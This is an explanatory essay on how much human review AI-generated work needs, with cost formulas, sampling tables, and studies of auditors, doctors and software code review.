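A firm can check for this problem by counting how many outputs each reviewer has sent back. If a tool gets 3% of its outputs wrong, the chance that 200 of them contain no error is about 0.2%. A reviewer who has signed 200 and returned none has almost certainly approved at least one that was wrong. The firm should then ask whether she missed errors or saw them and said nothing. It should also ask what happened to the last person who sent back an output that turned out to be right.

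## How much to trust and how much to check

Suppose an AI tool summarises 200 contracts for an auditor and saves her half an hour on each, or 100 hours in all. If she spends 40 minutes checking each summary against its contract, the checking takes 133 hours and she would have been better off without the tool. If she checks nothing and the tool gets 2% of the summaries wrong, four wrong summaries go into the audit file under her name. Most reviewers will want something in between, but they can still disagree widely about how much to check.

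### The case for trusting the machine

A review can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a tool gets a share p of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong ones, but she also replaces a share s of the right ones with something wrong. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − p) × s < p × d

If a tool is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 70% of its wrong outputs and spoils 5% of its right ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. With a tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same review raises the error rate from 2% to 5.5%. Her review would reduce errors with the better tool only if she spoiled fewer than about 1.4% of its right outputs.

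Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the typical assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison, so the rest don't show whether people improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

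The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations of person and tool, because it measures them against whichever scored higher alone, and the higher score tends to be partly luck. A firm has to decide whether to rely on the person or the tool before it knows which will do better.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI. Where people were better than the AI, combining the two beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. If newer models follow the same pattern, human review will make results worse on more tasks as the models improve.

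The best-known medical example is now dated because it used GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for doctors who had only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

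Doctors have gained more in some newer studies. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. With the model's suggestions, the mid-career doctors were more accurate than the senior doctors had been without them. But no group diagnosed the cases a second time without the model, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt.

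The doctors compared less well with the AI in the copilot study by Cusacovich and colleagues. After adjustment, their first diagnosis was right in 48% of consultations without the copilot's suggestions and 57% with them, although this difference was inconclusive. The copilot's main suggestion was right in about 62%. The comparison between doctors and copilot is rough, partly because the copilot could rate several diagnoses as highly likely. It also relied on the doctor to question the patient, so it wasn't working alone.

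People may be more useful doing a separate part of the task than judging every AI answer again. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They treat this as an idea for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. An auditor could divide the work by letting the tool extract dates and amounts from contracts while she decides whether the documents are complete.

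### The case for checking anyway

A tool can be more accurate than its reviewer on average and still make mistakes that she would spot at once. For example, she may be worse than the tool at reading contracts but know that the company has never borrowed £40 million. The experiments above mostly measure averages, so they give her no reason to ignore a conflict between the tool's output and something she knows.

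Machines also repeat their mistakes. If 100 juniors each process 40 invoices, they will probably make a variety of errors. One tool that misreads a discount clause may misread it in all 4,000 invoices. Nobody would bother to check one invoice for a £50 error, but 4,000 of those errors cost £200,000. The repetition also helps the reviewer, because finding the flaw in one invoice may be enough to correct the other 3,999.

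The harm can also spread beyond one firm. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that several organisations may buy the same system, so a shared weakness can cause failures in all of them. In finance, for example, many systems might misread the same news and start selling at the same time.

A good record on one task may not carry over to another. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 invented 21.3% of the references it supplied. *AutoAnalysis* used GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, to extract statistics from published papers. When another model checked the results from 30 of those papers, it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The models differed as well as the tasks, but a reviewer can't apply one error rate to everything AI does.

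### Whether unused skill fades

A reviewer who always starts from the machine's answer may lose the ability to judge it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, describe two ways this could happen. Experienced auditors may forget skills they no longer practise, and new auditors may never learn them, because firms now automate the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at audit firms, who were fairly relaxed about AI. Their firms introduced it for narrow tasks, generally left its use optional and trained junior staff. These are opinions, though, and come largely from people whose firms have invested heavily in AI.

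Older research gives more cause for concern. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a 2020 study by Asatiani and colleagues in which people who had relied on a system could no longer do the task themselves when it failed or their organisation stopped using it. In a 2011 study by Seow, novices who had to explore for themselves found more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. Neither study involved today's language models. Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning, but their evidence comes from high-school mathematics and concerns failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one.

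Ibrahim and colleagues accept some loss of skill in mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which may weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together while still making mistakes in all of them. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, add that automating routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones. If they are right, doctors would get less practice just as their cases became harder.

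To measure whether auditors lose skill after they start using an AI tool, a firm could have them review some documents without it, once before they start and again each year. It could then compare their results with those of colleagues who have not yet started using the tool. Without that comparison, the firm might mistake harder documents for fading skill.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when its expected saving exceeds its cost:

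p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss that finding the error would avoid, and C is the cost of the check. If p is 2% and d is 70%, a £200 check avoids an average loss of £700 when L is £50,000, so it is worth doing. When L is £5,000, the check avoids an average loss of only £70, which is less than it costs. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reviewer's skill fades and d falls by half.

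| Loss at stake | Expected saving if d is 70% | Expected saving if d is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £70 | £35 |
| £20,000 | £280 | £140 |
| £50,000 | £700 | £350 |

When £20,000 is at stake, a £200 check is worth its cost if a skilled reviewer does it, but not if the reviewer's skill has faded. If the firm then drops the check to save money, that reviewer gets even less practice. The firm could reasonably keep some loss-making checks as training.

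False alarms add to the cost. If the check wrongly challenges a share f of right outputs, and each needless challenge costs A to settle, the check pays when

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × A

Suppose the reviewer challenges 10% of correct outputs, and settling each challenge costs £1,000 because someone has to ring the client's lawyers. That adds £98 to the average cost of a check. The check on the £20,000 output now costs £298 and saves £280, so it no longer pays. If a false alarm leads the reviewer to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, A may be as large as L.

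The hardest number to find is p, but a reviewer often doesn't need it exactly. If we ignore false alarms, the £200 check on a £50,000 output pays as long as more than about 0.6% of outputs are wrong, so she should check if her best guess is between 1% and 5%. Suppose a model invents 21.3% of its references, as one did, and looking one up costs £2 and catches nine fakes in ten. Checking a reference then pays whenever a fake would do more than about £10 of damage.

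When an error can repeat, the sum at stake in the rule is the loss from everything the flaw affects, not just from the output being checked. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the tool has misread a clause in all 4,000 invoices, each for £50, and a £200 check has a 70% chance of finding the flaw. The check saves £2,800 on average, but counting only one invoice would put the expected saving at 70 pence.

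### What a sample can tell

A reviewer who can't check everything can check some claims at random. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, ten of which are wrong, and she checks 20. She has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the wrong claims. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a report is unreliable, but she will pick only one wrong claim on average, so even a successful sample leaves about nine errors in the report.

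The 66% figure also depends on her recognising every error she looks at. If she recognises 70% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 52%.

If all 20 checks come back clean, the report may still have many errors. At an error rate of 14%, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence she can rule out only rates above about 14%. If she recognises only 70% of errors, that limit rises to about 20%. The next table assumes that she recognises all of them.

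| Random checks, all clean | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. These figures apply to a tool's outputs in general. If a batch held only 200 claims, 150 clean checks would be much stronger evidence about that batch, because only 50 claims would remain unchecked.

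*AutoAnalysis* shows how little a small sample can establish. AI agents carried out almost the whole meta-analysis, and a model from a different company checked the statistics extracted from 30 of the 420 papers. It found no errors, but that result would not be surprising even if up to 38 of the 420 papers contained one. The checking model might also have missed the same errors as the first. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed another 30 papers at each stage themselves, and sensibly call their review a sanity check.

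Missing papers would be harder to find. The agents rejected about 13,000 records after reading only the title and abstract. If 1% of those rejections were mistakes, the agents would have dropped about 130 papers too early, although some would have been rejected after a full reading anyway. A random sample of 30 screening decisions would most likely include none of these mistakes.

Random sampling estimates the error rate, but checking the riskiest claims is better for finding errors. The auditor might check all 15 claims that could change her conclusion and a random 20 of the other 185. She should keep the two results separate, because six errors among the 15 risky claims don't mean 40% of the report is wrong. To look for omissions, she should also trace a few randomly chosen passages from the source to the report.

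### Testing the tool or reviewing its output

A firm can do much of its checking before anyone uses the tool. The FRC lets firms review a tool's outputs less extensively if it performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. Firms should review more if the tool often fails in tests or they are unsure how staff will use it.

A firm can save a lot of money by testing an AI tool thoroughly and then reviewing each output less, because it pays for the test once but for a review every time. If the test costs £30,000 and the results justify cutting the cost of each review from £15 to £5, the test pays for itself after 3,000 outputs. If an update forces the firm to repeat the test after 2,000 outputs, it will not have recovered the cost of the first test.

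Two of the FRC's hypothetical tools show how differently a firm can balance testing against review. Auditors must still read the board minutes themselves, so the firm can certify the tool that summarises them with more faults than it would otherwise tolerate. With the contract tool, auditors check only whether the risk scores as a whole fit what they know of the company, so the firm relies much more on its testing. They also use prewritten prompts, so they use the tool much as the testers did. When auditors write their own prompts, the FRC expects central tests to provide less confidence and suggests more review.

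The FRC also argues that a firm may tolerate a higher chance of deficient output from an AI procedure if the procedure would reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion by much more than the alternatives. Suppose 40 of a company's 5,000 contracts are risky. A tool that reads all 5,000 and spots 85% of the risky ones finds 34. An auditor who reads 100 contracts at random and makes no mistakes will find about one. Auditors usually choose their samples more cleverly, so the real gap would be smaller. The tool might also flag hundreds of harmless contracts that someone would have to read.

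Test results go out of date. The FRC suggests that a firm might recertify a tool when an update materially changes its performance, when staff want to use it for something materially different, when problems appear, when standards change or simply after some time. It also suggests monitoring outputs while the tool is in use. Checking a small random sample each month would do this and give the firm a current estimate of p.

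### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Firms rarely know d, the share of errors their reviewers catch, because nobody counts the errors reviewers miss. A firm can estimate d by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments. Someone alters a few outputs before review, keeps a list of the changes, and reverses them before anyone uses the outputs.

A firm can use the same exercise to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors and also finds seven real ones. If she catches 70% of real errors too, there were about ten, and about three remain. The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy for the AI models he tested, and a firm could easily make the same mistake. To avoid this, the firm should plant errors like those the tool has made before, including omissions.

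Twenty planted errors per reviewer are too few to rank individuals. A reviewer who catches 14 could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%. If ten reviewers catch 140 of 200, the firm can estimate their average rate at roughly 63% to 76%, which is precise enough for the cost rule. The firm should also count how often reviewers challenge outputs it knows are right.

Planted errors could also help reviewers improve, if the firm tells them afterwards what they missed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that combinations of people and AI did better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone when participants also got this feedback,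 and with worse results when they did not. At work, reviewers seldom learn whether an output they approved was wrong, so planted errors may be the only regular feedback they get.

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers may be more likely to overlook errors when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and planting makes errors less rare. But their catch rate may then be higher during the exercise than it normally is, especially if they know when it is taking place.

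### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule applies to each check separately, but a reviewer has only so many hours. If ten checks that would each save £700 fill her day, she should skip an eleventh that would save £280, even though it costs only £200. She should start with the checks that save the most per hour. As AI tools produce more work for the same reviewers, they will have to skip many checks that would pay for themselves.

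Software developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

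By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Not all of that increase is due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues links AI use to a 1.46-fold increase, but they could not assign the tools at random. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

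| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that humans reviewed with comments fell to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many without a comment.

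He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly. These results could mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, and for some changes that may be true. A company that had people read 89% of its pull requests was probably reviewing some where an error would hardly have mattered.

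However, these measures can't establish that. A merge rate shows how many changes got through review, so it is a poor measure of quality when review has become more lenient. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of the faults, they will revert 2%. If 6% are faulty and they notice a third, they will still revert 2%. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company also isn't typical, because it gave developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects.

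Broader evidence suggests that using AI does not always reduce review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed traces of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", apparently the contributors who automate the most. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. The fleet operators' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

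The company in He and colleagues' study could find out what it lost by reviewing less if it drew a random sample of the pull requests that nobody read and paid experienced developers to review them properly. A sample of 300 would be enough to tell a fault rate of 1% from one of 5%.
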